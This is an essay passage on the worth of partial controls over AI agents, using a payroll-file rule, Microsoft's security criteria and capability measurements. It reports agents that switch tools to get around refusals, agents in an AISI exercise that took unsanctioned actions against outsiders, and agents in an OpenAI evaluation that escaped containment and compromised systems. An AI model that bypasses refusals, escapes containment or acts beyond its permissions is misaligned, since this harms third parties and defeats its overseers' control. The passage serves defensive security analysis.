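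The criteria define a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of areas with different levels of trust. They list ten boundaries, including those between users, between ordinary programs and the kernel, and between virtual machines. A component that isn't on the list doesn't count as a boundary, even if customers assume it does.

Microsoft separately lists 16 defence-in-depth features, which add protection but may have limitations by design. It doesn't promise to fix a bypass of any of them. Two of the features resemble the payroll rule.

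| Protection | What it is meant to do | Does Microsoft intend to repair a bypass? |
|---|---|---|
| User boundary | Keep one user from reading or changing another's data without authorization | Yes |
| Windows Defender Application Control | Run only code that the policy allows | Yes, but not if the bypass uses a permitted application |
| AppLocker | Prevent unauthorized applications from running | No |
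| Controlled Folder Access | Protect chosen folders from applications that may be malicious | No |

The exception in the second row matters for agents because an agent's shell is a program the administrator has permitted. Even where Microsoft promises to maintain a control over which programs run, the promise doesn't cover what someone can do with a permitted program.

People who value partial controls can reply that the label only determines what Microsoft will repair, and that a feature without a guarantee can still make an attacker's work harder. One feature on the list, address space layout randomization, places a program's parts at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker may first have to find them. Microsoft says it continues to improve many of these features and pays rewards to people who find weaknesses in them, which it would have little reason to do if obstacles without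 a guarantee were worthless.

This is a good reply, but it supports the editor rule less than it may seem to. Microsoft explains that a bypass of a defence-in-depth feature poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker also needs a flaw in a security boundary or another technique, such as deceiving a user. An agent that bypasses the editor rule needs nothing more, because its account is allowed to write to the payroll file. If the administrator also limited the account, he could fairly describe the rule as defence in depth.

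A company can also turn an obstacle into a security boundary. Microsoft doesn't promise to repair User Account Control, which asks for consent before system-wide changes, and people found many ways around it. Microsoft then announced a successor, Administrator protection, as a "new security boundary". In *Evolving the Windows User Model*, a member of Microsoft's security staff who writes as spoofy (2025) traces many of the bypasses to the old design, which let a user's restricted and privileged programs share files and settings. The new design gives the privileged programs a separate account. It fully or partly blocked all but one of the 79 known bypasses that Microsoft tested.

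Project Zero (2026), a Google team that looks for security flaws, found nine ways past the new boundary and reports that all nine now have fixes. Both designs have had flaws, but a customer is better off with the one whose maker treats a bypass as a fault.

### Mistakes, outside attackers and persistent agents

The value of the editor rule depends on what the agent does after a refusal. Suppose the agent would mistakenly change the payroll file 100 times a year using the editor if there were no rule. If it switches to another tool after 10 per cent of refusals, the rule reduces the changes to 10. If it always switches, there are still 100. A clear refusal message may make switching less likely.

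These savings can disappear if people take more risks because of the rule. Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that redundancy encourages risk-taking. If the rule reduces mistaken changes from 10 to 4 per 1,000 tasks, but the company then feels safe enough to give the agent three times as many tasks, the total number of mistaken changes rises from 10 to 12.

Outside attackers vary more than mistakes do. Littlewood and Strigini describe a range from large crowds of vandals, whose behaviour people can measure and predict, to single attacks by hostile governments, for which past data are almost useless. *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (Perrow, 2011) similarly distinguishes random incidents from those that a strategic adversary aims at a chosen target. Cook's observation that failures rarely coincide applies to random incidents, but an adversary can look for failures that do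 coincide.

An attacker who sends the same message to thousands of companies may give up on one where the usual method fails, so even a small obstacle can protect that company. But an attacker who wants a particular company's salary data will look for another way. Agents weaken the obstacle in both cases, because the attacker may not need to know which tools the company has. If the attacker's text describes only the desired result, the agent may find a way to produce it.

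An agent that keeps searching is the hardest case for a partial control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described such agents in its August 2026 *Incident Report*, writing that, given a difficult objective, "the agent kept searching for a way through". AISI reports that it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs.

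AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against misuse, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some runs also had a faulty task description that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. An office agent would rarely work under such conditions, so the share of runs in which agents acted this way is little help in estimating how often office agents would. But the faulty description doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

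The incident is also evidence of what monitoring and human review are worth. The agents' actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. AISI then stopped every run within an hour, but the agents had already had up to three days, and AISI has since decided to monitor such tests as they run. In the most serious case, a volunteer who maintained an open-source project recognized a harmful change and rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but says the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

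One agent also left material online that later agents used. This breaks the assumption that attempts are independent, because a failed attempt can make the next one more likely to succeed.

| Threat | What a rule on one tool is worth | What raises its worth |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Often a lot, if the agent accepts the refusal | A clear reason for the refusal and a person to ask |
| Attackers who try many companies | Something, if it breaks their usual method | Protection that differs from what most companies have |
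| Attackers who want this company's data | Little, apart from a warning | A limit on the account, and an alarm that someone reads |
| An agent that keeps searching | Very little once it tries another tool | A limit on tries, and quick removal of its access |

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped containment and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a commentary on the incident for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, recommends that companies test whether they can withdraw an agent's credentials and stop its work. He also recommends logging what the agent attempted, what the system allowed and what it blocked. His company has an interest in such advice, but the advice is consistent with the fact that each attempt gives an agent another chance to get through. An alarm is of little use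 if the agent can keep trying while staff work out how to stop it.

### When attempts are cheap

A flawed layer can still make an attack harder and riskier, but this helps only if the added effort and risk deter the attacker. A person who wants to alter a salary may give up after an evening of failed attempts, because the work is tedious and the risk of discovery grows. An agent doesn't get bored, and another attempt may cost a few cents.

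AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures how quickly obstacles are losing their value. AISI gives models security tasks and compares the results with the time a human expert would need. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task leading models could complete with 80 per cent success had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

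On that trend, new models would be able to overcome an obstacle that takes an expert an hour about nine months after they could overcome the 16-minute one. Newer models have improved faster than the trend. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI warns that its fitted curve isn't a forecast and that the six tasks are a small sample covering only some of the skills an attacker needs.

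A model's chance of success also depends on how many attempts it can make. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each of these tasks (a token is a short piece of text, such as part of a word). In longer exercises it allowed up to 100 million and found that results would probably still improve with more. An attacker who fails with a small number of tokens can therefore improve their chances by using more, without learning anything new about the target.

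In those longer exercises, the agents attacked small simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one network in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. But the networks were undefended, and the agent started with access to them. Nobody was watching for alarms or withdrawing credentials, so we can learn little from the results about how well such measures would work. AISI plans to add active defences to later exercises.

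These findings reduce the value of any layer that only makes a task longer or more tedious. They have less effect on layers that require something an agent can't get by trying again. An agent can't obtain the payroll department's approval by working faster, or use a credential that no program on its computer can reach. Easy retries also don't help much if the third refusal suspends the agent's account, at least until the agent gets another one.

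Defenders can also use agents to try many bypasses with little effort. Over two weeks, AISI staff used advanced models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its research platform, and they found and fixed several real ones. The payroll administrator could make a copy of the office system with invented salaries and have an agent look for every way to change them. The agent might miss some, but he could close the routes it found, or put alarms on them, before giving it access to the real file.
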